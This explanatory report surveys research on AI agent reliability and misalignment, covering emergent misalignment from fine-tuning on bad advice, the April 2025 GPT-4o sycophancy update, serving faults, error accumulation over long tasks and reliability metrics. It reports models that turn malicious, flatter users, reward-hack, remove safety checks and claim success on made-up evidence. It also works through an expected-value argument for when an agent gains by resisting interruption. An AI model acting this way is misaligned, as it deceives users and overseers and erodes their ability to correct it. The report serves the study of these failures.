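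Wang and colleagues reproduced the effect and tested for it in eight other fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. They generated 6,000 questions in each field and used GPT-4o to write correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Fine-tuning on every set of wrong answers caused broad misbehaviour, and fine-tuning on the correct answers did not. After fine-tuning on bad advice about cars, for instance, GPT-4o answered a request for ways to make money quickly by suggesting bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice, and it is harder to catch by skimming the training data.

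Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. When a grader rewarded o3-mini for inaccurate answers in a narrow field, the model became more malicious elsewhere. This is surprising because the grader returned only a score, which carries far less information than 6,000 written answers.

The explanation that Wang and colleagues propose is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, including malicious ones. Suppose the model starts with a 99% probability of writing as a helpful assistant, who gives bad car advice 1% of the time, and a 1% probability of writing as a malicious character, who gives it 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, one piece of bad advice raises the probability of the malicious character to

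$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.01} \approx 48\%$$

and a second raises it to about 99%. Training changes weights gradually and does not literally apply Bayes' rule, but the example shows why advice about cars could affect answers about money. The malicious character accounts for the training data, and it has other habits too.

The researchers tested this by applying a sparse autoencoder to GPT-4o. This tool breaks a model's internal vectors into separate patterns, in this case 2.1 million of them. They picked out the patterns that had become more active after fine-tuning and changed their strength directly. The most influential pattern normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Several other influential patterns related to sarcasm.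 As with the "spider" and "ant" experiment, these interventions are better evidence than a readout alone.

This account doesn't explain why the model learns a broadly malicious character. A character who is honest about everything except cars would fit the training data just as well, so something must make the broadly malicious one easier to learn. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules to see whether a model could learn one narrow task equally well with less damage elsewhere, and found no strong example. They also found that the misbehaviour varies a lot between questions. The model's internal activity on a question *before* fine-tuning partly predicted how it would answer afterwards, so the side effects may be partly foreseeable.

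Most of the experiments used large amounts of deliberately bad data, so they may overstate the risk to a company that fine-tunes a model for ordinary work. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, visible misbehaviour appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was wrong. When they used human-written data that contained natural errors, models that still wrote coherently gave malicious answers less than 1% of the time. Training on secure code for 35 short steps nearly eliminated the misbehaviour, though some other bad habits did not fully return to their original levels. The 44 questions also measure only what a model writes, not whether it would take harmful actions.

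However, the malicious pattern grew stronger when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the score on the 44 questions was still 0%, so a developer who relied on those questions would have seen no warning.

The same paper describes a less artificial case that nobody had planned. OpenAI had trained an internal version of GPT-4o to answer every request, including harmful ones. Of its answers to the test questions, 7% counted as misaligned. In about half of these, the user had asked a harmless question about a problem in their life, and the model recommended suicide. Fine-tuning on harmless human-written data raised the misalignment to up to three times its original level. The researchers don't know whether other models would react the same way.

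### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Companies also change the models in products that people already use. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that the company released in ChatGPT over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April, which took about a day. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

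The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so this reward favoured agreement. OpenAI's early assessment is that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI had rewritten the model's hidden instructions as an emergency measure, so a difference between the instructions before and after the rollback was to be expected and is not in itself evidence of another cause. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator said he had extracted the instructions and found such a difference.

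OpenAI had four kinds of evidence before the release:

| Check | Result | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Generally good | None of the tests for release measured sycophancy |
| Safety tests | OpenAI ran them before the trial with users | They focused mostly on harm by malicious users |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | The measurements did not show the problem in enough detail |
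| Hands-on use by experts | Some said the model felt slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to the good results elsewhere |

A deeper weakness of the trial was that its measurements included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that the new reward used. If training pushes a model towards answers that please users but are less honest, a test that counts pleased users will show an improvement. The drug pump has the same problem, because its reward and its safety record come from the same blood tests.

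OpenAI's written rules for its models already discouraged flattery. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune he was concerned that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals clearly differed from the ones the company wanted. The failure was detectable, since experts who tried the model noticed something. OpenAI later said that releasing the update was the wrong decision and promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the measurements look good.

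OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that the company's models increasingly put goblins and gremlins into their metaphors, starting with GPT-5.1. OpenAI had trained a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT and had unknowingly given high rewards to metaphors about creatures. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, that personality wrote only 2.5% of responses but accounted for 66.7% of goblin mentions. By those figures, goblins appeared almost 80 times as often in its responses as in others. A feedback loop in training also spread the habit to other personalities.

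The goblin habit was harmless, but a reward meant for one optional style had affected the whole product across several generations of models. OpenAI explains that no sudden drop in a test score pointed to a particular change. The same mechanism could spread a habit that is harder to spot.

### Three serving faults at Anthropic in 2025

A model's behaviour can change even when its weights stay the same, because it also depends on the software that runs the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in this software that made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025.

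The first began on 5 August, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer texts. This initially affected only 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread traffic between servers sent many more requests to the wrong servers, with a peak of 16% in one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had bad results repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

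The second fault came from a setting that Anthropic introduced on 25 August. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A user who asked a question in English might find a Thai word in the middle of the answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.

The third fault involved a workaround that Anthropic's engineers added in December 2024. The company's software discards very unlikely tokens before drawing one at random. Some calculations on its chips used more digits than others, so different parts of the program could identify different tokens as the most probable, and sometimes the most probable token was lost. In August 2025, the engineers fixed this mismatch and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a separate bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens quickly. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong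 results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Whether it failed could even depend on whether debugging tools were switched on.

These were ordinary software faults, and engineers could trace them to particular changes. But they were harder to notice than an error in a payroll program, which an accountant can find by checking the sum. A language model has no single correct output for most requests and makes mistakes even when everything works, so the first complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback.

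Anthropic had run standard tests, tried the changes by hand, and released them to small groups first. Its tests did not show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, which a test that scores only the final answer does not detect. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users had seen the problem. Complaints began in early August, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late that month. It reversed the faulty setting on 2 September and began fixing the other two faults on 4 September. It has since built tests that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and it planned to run quality tests continuously on the systems customers use.

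### Would capable agents seek power?

Reward hacking concerns one badly chosen score, but a more general argument holds that agents with very different goals would behave dangerously in similar ways because they would share the same instrumental goals. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher quoted by Maham and Küspert, argues that an agent would naturally develop the subgoal of understanding and controlling its environment, since this helps it achieve many of its other goals, and that this could endanger others. Avoiding interruption is a simpler example of an instrumental goal.

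Suppose an agent has a task worth $W$ and will complete it with probability $p$ if nobody stops it. Someone will stop it with probability $q$, and preventing this would cost the agent $c$. If the agent allows interruption, it can expect $(1-q)pW$. If it prevents interruption, it can expect $pW - c$. Preventing it is better whenever

$$q\,p\,W > c$$

With $W = 100$, $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.1$, the agent gains by resisting whenever it gives up less than 9 to do so. The formula is the same whether the task is curing a disease or booking a flight, and the agent doesn't need to want to survive for its own sake.

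The argument assumes that the agent chooses its actions by comparing their consequences over a long enough period for resistance to benefit it, and that it assigns only a small penalty, $c$, to resisting. If training gives the agent a strong enough aversion to interfering with the people in charge of it, $c$ is large and the conclusion no longer follows. Reward hacking makes this aversion harder to rely on, because a model can appear to have it in training if the grader misses the cases where the model does interfere.

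The evidence in 2023 was thin. Researchers at Anthropic had tested models for a stated "desire for power" and "desire for wealth", but such tests measure what a model writes about itself, and the human writing that models learn from contains many expressions of both desires. Maham and Küspert also cite Cicero, Meta's model for playing a strategy game. After its servers had been offline for a few minutes, Cicero explained its absence by saying it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. This was false, but a human player might type the same thing, and it's hard to see what plan it served.

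Evidence from later models is more relevant. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the model that had learned to cheat was also more likely to remove a safety check that blocked its objective, which is close to what the argument predicts. METR had access to internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Progress Report* (2026), which concludes that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge.

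The main objection is that the failures people observe often look confused rather than purposeful. Hägele and colleagues, whose work is discussed in the last section, found that errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer, whereas seeking power over many steps would require consistency. Some apparently malicious behaviour is also a sign that the model has broken down. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on ordinary human-written data, incoherent and malicious answers appeared together after only five to ten training steps. Even the coherent cases of emergent misalignment show little sign of a plan. A model that recommends robbing a bank gains nothing from the robbery, and strengthening the malicious pattern in GPT-4o made it write like a comically evil character.

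But reward hacking doesn't look like confusion. A model that cheats on 80% of its programming tasks is behaving consistently, and the models that METR tested found ways to raise their scores in tasks with different set-ups. They were pursuing a goal, although it was a high score on the current task and we needn't assume it lasted beyond that. So the objection is strong against the claim that today's models steadily pursue power, but much weaker against the claim that they will remove an obstacle when doing so helps them finish a task.

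An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying whether a safety check slows down the model's work. If the model removes the check only when the check slows it down, the removal is probably a means to an end. If it removes the check about as often when it gains nothing by doing so, carelessness is the better explanation. In Wang and colleagues' scenarios, the safety check always conflicted with the objective, so their results fit both explanations.

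## How errors accumulate over long tasks

Maham and Küspert expected the danger of accidents to grow as models act for longer on their own, and part of the reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose an agent has to move an online shop's records to a new database, which takes $n$ steps. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, whatever happened before, and the agent never repairs a mistake, the whole task succeeds with probability

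$$P(\text{success}) = p^n$$

With $p = 0.99$ and $n = 100$, the chance of completing every step is about 37%, so an agent that gets 99% of its steps right fails almost two in three tasks of this length. If irrelevant text in its input lowers its accuracy to 98%, the chance drops to 13%.

The same formula makes small improvements valuable. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve it for the number of steps $H_s$ at which the chance of success falls to $s$:

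$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

An agent with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing a 69-step task, and raising its accuracy to 99.9% extends that to 693 steps. A test of single steps would show an improvement of less than one percentage point, although the agent can now complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

Both formulas assume that errors are independent, equally likely at every step, and impossible to repair. Real agents break all three assumptions to some degree, and researchers have tried to find out how much this matters.

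### METR's time horizons

Real tasks don't come divided into equal steps, so METR measures their length by how long a skilled person needs. Kwa and colleagues introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing. To estimate it, METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs the model as an agent on the same tasks, normally six times each. It then fits a curve for the chance of success against task length and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

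The time horizon measures how hard a task an agent can complete, not how long it can work unsupervised. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The test tasks are tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and agents do worse on messier tasks.

Horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019, and the pace has increased. Using a larger set of tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1, METR (2026) estimated that horizons have doubled every 89 days since 2024. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. As of August 2026, the newest entry on METR's page was an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

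METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Few of the tasks take a person that long, so the point where the curve crosses 50% lies beyond most of the data. A model that completes nearly all the tasks could have a horizon of 20 hours or 100, and a few lucky or unlucky runs on the longest tasks would change the estimate a lot. The estimate also depends on the choice of curve. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting method, and its estimates for recent models fell by up to 20%.

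### Ord's constant failure rate

An agent that can do a day's work can't necessarily do two days' work by carrying on for longer. Ord (2025) explains why in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* If the agent has a 50% chance of getting Monday's work right and the same chance on Tuesday, it has only a 25% chance of getting both right.

His model replaces steps with minutes of human working time and assumes the same risk of failure in each minute. The chance of completing a task of length $t$ is then

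$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

where $T_{50}$ is the 50% horizon. It works like the half-life of a radioactive atom, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Setting $S(t)$ to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

$$T_{80} = \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5}\,T_{50} \approx 0.32\,T_{50}$$

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the AI models in METR's original data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. From that figure, Ord's statistical model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, close to METR's estimate of 15. Ord considered the difference to be within the margin of error.

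The constant-rate model was much less accurate for Claude Opus 4.5. METR's first estimate, in December 2025, gave a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. From that figure, the constant-rate model predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR's estimate was 27 minutes. If the 27 minutes were right and the failure rate were constant, Opus 4.5 would complete only 9% of tasks lasting 4 hours 49 minutes, not 50%. Its success rate therefore dropped earlier than the constant-rate model predicts, but then declined more slowly. Estimates for a single AI model are noisy, so this case doesn't refute the constant-rate model, but analyses of other AI models also provide evidence against it.

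### Why the constant rate misses

The obvious explanation is that the risk of failure changes during a task. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use to describe how machine parts fail:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^{\kappa}}$$

$\lambda$ sets the time scale and $\kappa$ sets how the risk changes over time. If $\kappa = 1$, the risk is constant. If $\kappa$ is below 1, the risk is highest at the start and then falls. Hamilton found values of $\kappa$ below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and dropped the assumption of a constant rate.

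The difference is largest for short tasks that have to go right almost every time. Starting from a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, the two curves give these horizons:

| Required success rate | Constant rate | Weibull, $\kappa = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 93 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 90% | 44 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes | 15 seconds |

Even the Weibull curve gives a longer 80% horizon than METR's 27 minutes. Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have a lower, more human value of $\kappa$, which would have explained the gap, but the fit gave a value similar to other models', which puzzled him. He also notes that METR's own curve fits slightly better than the Weibull curve but gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. Nobody knows which is right. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. But if an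 agent is connected to a payment system or a machine, its 99% horizon is more useful to its owner than its 50% horizon.

A falling curve doesn't show that the risk falls during a task, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent's failure rate is constant within each task, with a half-life of 1 hour on half the tasks and 16 hours on the others. Its overall 50% horizon is about 3 hours and its 80% horizon is about 40 minutes, whereas a single constant rate with the same 50% horizon would give an 80% horizon of 58 minutes. The hard tasks cause most of the failures at short lengths, and the easy ones account for most of the successes at long lengths, so the agent seems to become safer as it works even though its risk never changes within any task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

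There is good evidence that difficulty varies this much. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six runs on about a third, failed in all six on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If length alone determined its chance of success, it would succeed in all six runs on only about 6% of the shortest of these tasks, and on even fewer of the longer ones.

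Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves like METR's often cannot distinguish these explanations, because the same curve can come from a falling, constant or rising risk within each task, depending on how difficulty varies. Repeated runs provide more information. If the risk is constant within each task, two runs at length $t$ should both succeed exactly as often as one run at length $2t$. If they both succeed more often, the risk rises.

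In METR's data, Zhao found no model for which the risk clearly fell, and some evidence that it rose for the five strongest models in the older set of tasks. That evidence is fragile. It disappeared in the newer set when he used only tasks on which METR had timed people, and it depends on assumptions that can't be tested with the data, such as that task difficulty varies by the same amount at every task length. The paper is also a single-author preprint, and Zhao says AI assistants did much of the derivation. But his finding that a horizon curve alone can't establish a falling risk rests on well-known mathematics, and it undermines Ord and Hamilton's interpretation of their fits. Finding out what happens during a task requires experiments that follow the agent step by step.

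### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues designed a task in which every step was easy. They gave each model a list of common words, each paired with a number, such as "apple" with 17. On every turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge.

Nearly all the models got the first turn right. Without step-by-step reasoning, however, even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also declined. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong, so carrying forward a wrong total would not by itself lower this accuracy.

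The decline could come from the growing length of the conversation or from the errors in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. When the history was completely correct, very large models were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more new errors the models made, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. This is probably because models learn in pretraining to continue text in the way it has gone so far, and the most plausible continuation of a record full of mistakes is another mistake.

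Under self-conditioning, $p^n$ with a fixed $p$ overestimates the chance of success, since the first mistake lowers the accuracy of every later step. At least in this task, Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on avoided this effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 was the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Deleting old turns also helped, but this works only if the agent doesn't need them. Telling models to recheck their previous answers gave mixed results, partly because they made mistakes while checking.

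It is less clear how often self-conditioning affects real agents. The researchers reviewed annotated failures from three more realistic tests and judged that about 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. They looked for agents that repeated earlier mistakes, but an agent can also repeat a mistake because it never understood the problem.

Reasoning did not solve the problem in a study of ordinary conversations. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took 600 instructions that models usually handled well and split them into pieces. In one example, a simulated user first asks how long Jay will need to get ready for a snowball fight, and only later reveals that he makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. The researchers tested 15 models in more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

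Models performed 39% worse on average when the information arrived in pieces over several messages. When a single message listed all the same pieces, they kept 95% of their normal performance, so splitting up the instructions had not made them much harder to understand. Models did worse over several messages even though they often had several attempts and the conversation ended as soon as they gave a correct answer.

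Each model tried each instruction ten times in each format. A model's score on its best attempts fell by only 16%, but the gap between its best and worst attempts more than doubled. Setting the temperature to zero helped little, and GPT-4o's gap was still about 30 points.

Models often guessed the missing details, proposed a full solution too early and then stuck to it. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did about as badly as the others. They wrote longer answers, which tended to contain more assumptions. This doesn't necessarily contradict the results on running totals, because the model there always had all the information and could calculate the answer afresh, whereas here reasoning couldn't supply facts that the user hadn't mentioned yet.

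*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that models do worse in these conversations because they misunderstand what the user means, not because they lack ability. It reports that a method for correcting the misunderstanding greatly reduces the drop in performance. This explanation makes the problem look easier to fix, and it fits the finding that models guess too early. Restating all the information at the end also raised GPT-4o's score from 59 to 77, still below the 93 it scored when it had everything from the start. Until a product includes such a remedy, an agent that acts on its first guess can do damage before the user has finished explaining.

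### How coding agents' failures develop

*Failure as a Process*, a July 2026 study led by a different Zhao (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), examined complete records of agents doing tasks such as setting up software through a command line, where a user types commands to the computer. The researchers combined seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, with three programs for running them as agents. After filtering, 1,794 runs on 89 tasks remained, and 1,184 of those runs had failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted notes on each failed run, and two people checked the whole record and decided the labels.

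The researchers marked three points in each failed run: the error that decided the outcome, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble. The median failed run lasted 27 steps. Half of the failed runs had made the decisive error by step 7, and half had passed the point of no recovery by about step 12. Among runs that showed a visible sign of trouble, the median first sign came at about step 16.

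In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside an existing code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository's folder failed without printing anything, and it continued as if the command had worked. By step 6 it had settled on the wrong folder, where it wrote page after page. The first error message came at step 23, when it tried to save its work to the repository. The mistake only wasted effort, but an agent told to clear out old files could have deleted the wrong ones in the 17 steps before that message.

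The median can be early even if the first steps are no more dangerous than later ones. If every step carried a 10% risk of a decisive error, the median would also be step 7 and the average would be step 10. The measured average was about 12, so the timing is fairly close to what a constant rate would produce. The comparison is rough because it leaves out the successful runs and combines tasks of different difficulty.

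The assumption that agents can't repair mistakes fits much less well. Agents recovered from at least one error in 71% of the successful runs. Warning signs appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs, but agents responded to at least one before it was too late in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones. An agent that repairs most of its mistakes can complete far longer tasks than $p^n$ suggests. Kwa and colleagues likewise attribute much of the growth in time horizons to agents becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes.

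In 58% of failures, the decisive error came from overlooking or misreading information the agent already had or could have checked, rather than from a lack of skill. The most common cause, at 31%, was acting on an unverified assumption, as GPT-5 did with the folder.

In the median run, the point of no recovery came one step after the decisive error, which left little time to step in, although 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps. "No recovery" here means only that the agent didn't recover, and a person who stepped in might still have saved the task. The researchers also tested whether another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could detect trouble by reading the record up to a given step. When it reported that a run was past recovery, it was right 82% of the time, but it caught at most 29% of such cases and rarely gave advance warning.

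After the point of no recovery, only 18% of failed runs stopped quickly. Many agents kept repairing the wrong problem or repeated an approach that had already failed. In 26% of failed runs, the agent claimed success based on made-up evidence, and this usually began at or after the point of no recovery. The models tested completed fewer than half of the tasks, so newer ones may behave differently. But anyone who relies on such an agent's final report will miss some failures, and the next program or person may build on work that was never done.

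## What reliability tests measure and what they miss

Developers usually test an agent by giving it a set of tasks and measuring its accuracy, which is the share it completes. Time horizons also summarise how often an agent succeeds. But an agent with 90% accuracy might fail the same tenth of its tasks every time, or it might have a one-in-ten chance of failing any task. When it fails, it might misname a folder or delete one. Anyone connecting the agent to a payment system needs to know how predictable its failures are and how much damage they could do.

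Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured these differences in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They define reliability by four dimensions that recur in the safety rules of industries such as aviation and nuclear power:

| Dimension | Question |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing when it repeats a task? |
| Robustness | Does it still succeed when the wording, data format or tools change slightly? |
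| Predictability | Does its stated confidence show when it is likely to fail? |
| Safety | How often does it break a rule, and how bad are the consequences? |

### How the four measures work

To measure consistency, Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times and give it the score

$$(2p - 1)^2$$

where $p$ is the share of its runs that succeeded. An agent's consistency is its average score over all the tasks. If an agent solves a task in four of five runs, $p$ is 0.8 and the task scores $(2 \times 0.8 - 1)^2 = 0.36$. A task that it solves in three of five runs scores only 0.04. Five successes score 1, and so do five failures, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent.

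An agent with 90% accuracy that always fails the same tenth of its tasks scores 1 for consistency, and its owner can give those tasks to a person. An agent with a 90% chance of solving any task averages about 0.71 when each task is run five times.

The researchers also compare which actions an agent takes in each run, in what order, and how much time and money it uses.

Robustness is accuracy under changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. If an agent solves 80% of tasks normally and 60% when somebody rewords the instructions, its score is 0.75. Other tests change the format of the data, for example from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM", or make the agent's tools time out and return errors.

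For predictability, the researchers ask the agent after each task how confident it is, from 0 to 100. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 70% of the tasks for which it states 70% confidence. That isn't enough to be useful, though. An agent that succeeds on 70% of its tasks and states 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its owner learns nothing about which results to check. The researchers therefore also measure discrimination, which is how often the agent gives a success a higher confidence than a failure. The Brier score combines the two. It starts from the squared error of each confidence statement,

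$$(c - y)^2$$

where $c$ is the stated confidence as a fraction, and $y$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The researchers average this over all the tasks and subtract the result from 1, so that a higher score is better. The agent that always states 70% scores 0.79. Another agent with the same accuracy that states 95% for its successes and 30% for its failures scores 0.97.

To measure safety, a separate model, GPT-4o, reads the record of each run and looks for broken rules. For a customer-service agent, the rules include verifying the customer's identity and refunding the right amount. Each run that breaks a rule gets a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and the safety score is

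$$R_{\text{safety}} = 1 - P(\text{violation}) \times \mathbb{E}[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}]$$

Rabanser and colleagues leave the safety score out of their overall reliability score, which averages the other three dimensions, because averaging can hide a rare disaster. The safety score has the same weakness. An agent that breaks a rule in 4% of tasks, always with low severity, scores 0.99, and so does one that breaks a rule in 1% of tasks, always with the highest severity. Anyone choosing between the two would need to look separately at severe violations, which the paper also counts.

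### What improved between 2024 and 2026

The models range from Claude 3 Haiku, released in March 2024, to Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May 2026. Each worked as an agent on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and combining several pieces of information. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent talks to a customer, looks up bookings, and changes or refunds them. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26.

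Every agent did every task five times. The researchers set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it, so most of the remaining variation in those models came from sources such as rounding. They also had GPT-4o rewrite each instruction five times to imitate real users, with typos, abbreviations and unfinished sentences.

Accuracy rose steadily on both τ-bench and GAIA, but overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Some dimensions of reliability changed much more than others.

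Calibration improved noticeably, and Claude models did especially well. Older models were often very confident about tasks they had failed. Discrimination also improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it stayed about the same or got worse. Recent models are therefore better at estimating how often they succeed on GAIA tasks, but no better at identifying which ones they failed.

Recent models also broke far fewer rules on τ-bench. Most of the remaining violations were of low or moderate severity, and wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind.

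Consistency barely improved, and even the newest models often failed tasks they had solved in another run. Smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order.

In the robustness tests, most models did nearly as well as normal when tools failed or data formats changed, but rewording the instructions considerably lowered several models' accuracy on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues find this contrast counterintuitive.

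Part of the explanation may be that the fault test was mild. It introduced a fault into 20% of tool calls, but according to the paper's pseudocode, the testing software then retried the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. All three retries fail $0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 \approx 10\%$ of the time, so the agent would receive an error in about 2% of its calls. An agent that makes 20 calls would have about a one-in-three chance of receiving any error.

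Faulty tasks also distort these measures. When the researchers removed the faulty airline tasks, predictability and safety scores rose for almost every agent. An agent that solves a task correctly and says so looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two sets of tasks cover little of what agents do, and that they used only one program to run the agents on each set. The model that judges safety can make mistakes. Testing at a temperature of zero may make agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. The researchers also argue that their measures could have revealed the weaknesses behind several public failures, including one in which a coding agent deleted a company's database. But they matched the measures to the failures afterwards, and the evidence would be much stronger if low scores predicted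 which agents later caused accidents.

### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

Reliability is worth measuring separately from accuracy because two agents with the same accuracy below 100% can fail in very different ways. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that a model that always succeeds is automatically consistent, but they point out that current models are far from 100% accuracy on realistic tasks and that researchers keep making harder tests.

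The reply is right about difficult tasks, but the objection becomes stronger well before accuracy reaches 100%. An agent with accuracy $a$ can't have a consistency score below $(2a-1)^2$. At 60% accuracy, the score can be anywhere from 0.04 to 1, so the owner learns a lot by measuring it. At 99%, it must be at least 0.96, so measuring it adds little.

However, this argument doesn't apply to safety. An agent with 99% accuracy can still do something disastrous in the other 1% of tasks. It can even break a rule while succeeding at a task. In one of the paper's examples, an airline agent changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller knows the booking number. The caller happens to be the right person, so an accuracy test would count this as a success, but an impostor who guessed a booking number could exploit the same shortcut.

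Rabanser and colleagues also point out that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that suggests the same ideas every time would score high on consistency but be of little use.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose an agent completes every test without a serious failure. Its true failure rate could still be above zero, because a rare failure might simply not have occurred yet. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, start from a formula that applies to any system tested as a black box. If each trial fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in $n$ trials is

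$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

The chance of a clean record is therefore $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If an agent passes all $n$ trials, its failure rate is below $3/n$ with 95% confidence. An agent that fails more often than that would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all.

A hundred runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 3%. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 such runs. If one run fails, the total needed rises to about 47,000.

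In the reliability study, each agent did 26 τ-bench tasks five times under normal conditions, for a total of 130 runs. If an agent broke no rules in 130 independent runs, a developer could be 95% confident only that it breaks them in less than about 2.3% of runs. But runs of the same task aren't independent, because a task that causes no trouble once will probably cause none the next time. Counting only the 26 separate tasks raises the upper limit to about 11%. The study had enough runs to compare models, which was its purpose, but far too few to show that severe failures are rare.

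Getting 30,000 runs is feasible when tasks are short. At five minutes each, they would take 2,500 hours, and a developer running 100 copies of the agent at once could finish in about a day. Tasks that take an agent several hours would take far longer to repeat that many times. Somebody also has to judge whether each run succeeded, and mistakes in those judgments can affect the result more than the number of runs does.

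### The aviation target

The US Federal Aviation Administration aims for at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argues that this is not unreasonable. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

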